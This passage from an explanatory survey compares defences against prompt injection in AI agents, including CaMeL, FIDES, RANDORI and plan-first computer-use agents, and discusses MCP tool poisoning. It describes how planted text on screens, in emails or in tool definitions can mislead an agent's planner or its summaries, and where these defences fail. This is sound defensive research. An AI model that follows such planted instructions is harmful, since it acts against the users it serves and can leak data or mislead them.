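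RANDORI's advantage over CaMeL is probably smaller than it looks. RANDORI implements only some of CaMeL's policies, and the comparison used only 16 tasks, each run three times, so the margins of error range from 19 to 27 percentage points. Policies also reduced task completion in TypeGuard, another recent system. Garby and colleagues cite results in which TypeGuard completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without policies and 8 with them. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions.

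Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect this way, because they normally look at the screen before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues had a planner write the whole program without seeing the screen. The program includes branches for what might appear, such as a cookie banner, and a reader reports which case applies. These programs averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and five calls for AgentDojo.

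On the 109 tasks that an undefended agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed, the protected version succeeded 28.4% of the time in one attempt and completed 56.9% at least once in five attempts. The paper's claim to retain "up to 57%" of performance uses the five-attempt figure, but someone would still have to recognise which attempt had worked. Planted text couldn't add actions to the program, but false content on the screen could mislead the model reading it and send the program down the wrong branch. The researchers' extra checks didn't reliably prevent this.

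The CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. A FIDES version used 29.6 times as many, because it resent the full history to the planner at every step. *ToolFence* (2026) found that CaMeL was significantly slower on AgentDojo tasks than filters and other light defences, partly because its programs are longer than ordinary tool calls.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to several agents that work together, and *CaMeLoT* extends it by adding checks on a plan before it runs. With such checks, a system could avoid stopping at a call when earlier steps may already have changed something. All the measurements here come from benchmarks, so they don't show how often these designs would frustrate people in everyday products.

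### Where the designs get in the way

In some requests, the operations to run depend on the contents of a document. If Maya says, "Work through the checklist Daniel sent me," the assistant can't know the steps before it reads the list. Costa and colleagues classified only 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks as depending on what the agent reads in this way, but 43.8% of its banking tasks. Many of those banking tasks involve reading a file and following the instructions in it, which FIDES is meant to block.

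Restricted answers and endorsement recover some of these tasks at a known risk. Foerster and colleagues also argue that many tasks only seem to depend on what the agent sees, because a good planner can foresee the likely cases. In their tests, the choice of planner affected success much more than the choice of model that looked at the screen. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that fewer tasks will be lost as models get better at planning. That seems plausible for tasks that fail because of mistakes in the program, but a better planner still can't know what is on Daniel's checklist.

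Someone also has to write the policies. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he finds such rules hard himself and is nervous about leaving them to ordinary users. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, expect a company with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicate and contradictory policies. They recommend rules that many tools can reuse, such as "share only within the company". FIDES needed only three general policies for its tests, which suggests that each new tool needn't require a new policy, although its data still needs correct labels.

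When a policy can't allow a call, the system usually asks the user, which brings back the problem of people approving requests without reading them. CaMeL's designers acknowledge this. Tallam and Miller would allow most reads after a basic check, ask for a light confirmation when untrusted data influences a change to the user's own files, and require stronger approval for emails and payments. They report no test of this scheme, but its questions should be easier to answer than a general "Allow this tool?" Maya would see that Bob's address came from notes that other people can edit, and she could check it against an old email.

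These designs also do little about planted text that only changes what the user reads. An email can still make the reader return an empty or false summary, and Maya may act on it. Tallam and Miller suggest scanning answers for suspicious instructions and links, but attackers could try to get past that filter too.

### Using them with other people's MCP servers

An MCP application can put any of these checks between its model and a server. Gaire and colleagues note that human approval is often the only defence there now. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that nobody has yet built a capability-based design like CaMeL's specifically for MCP.

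The main difficulty is that a planner must read tool definitions to know which calls it can write. FIDES explicitly assumes that these definitions are trustworthy. If a server's author puts an instruction in one, the planner reads it before trusted and untrusted text are separated. The application therefore needs to review and pin the definitions before the planner reads them. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* similarly recommends that a person approve every new or changed description.

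| Design | Use with an unfamiliar MCP server |
|---|---|
| Fixed menu | Works if the developer writes the menu and the calls, so the model reads neither definitions nor results |
| Plan before reading | Protects the choice of calls from planted results, but not from planted definitions |
| CaMeL or FIDES | Can label all results untrusted, but needs reviewed definitions and a policy for each kind of call |
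| Rule of Two | Works without changes to the server, if the session holds no private data or a person supervises |

In the last row, the server counts as an outsider. Its results are untrusted input, and every call sends it data, so the session already has two of the three properties. Meta suggests that tools could declare which properties they have, so that applications could apply the rule automatically. Applications would have to treat those declarations as cautiously as they treat MCP's annotations.

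CaMeL and FIDES also work only if every call and result passes through their own software. A provider-run connection bypasses that software, so a developer who wants to use either design with MCP should have the application run its own client.
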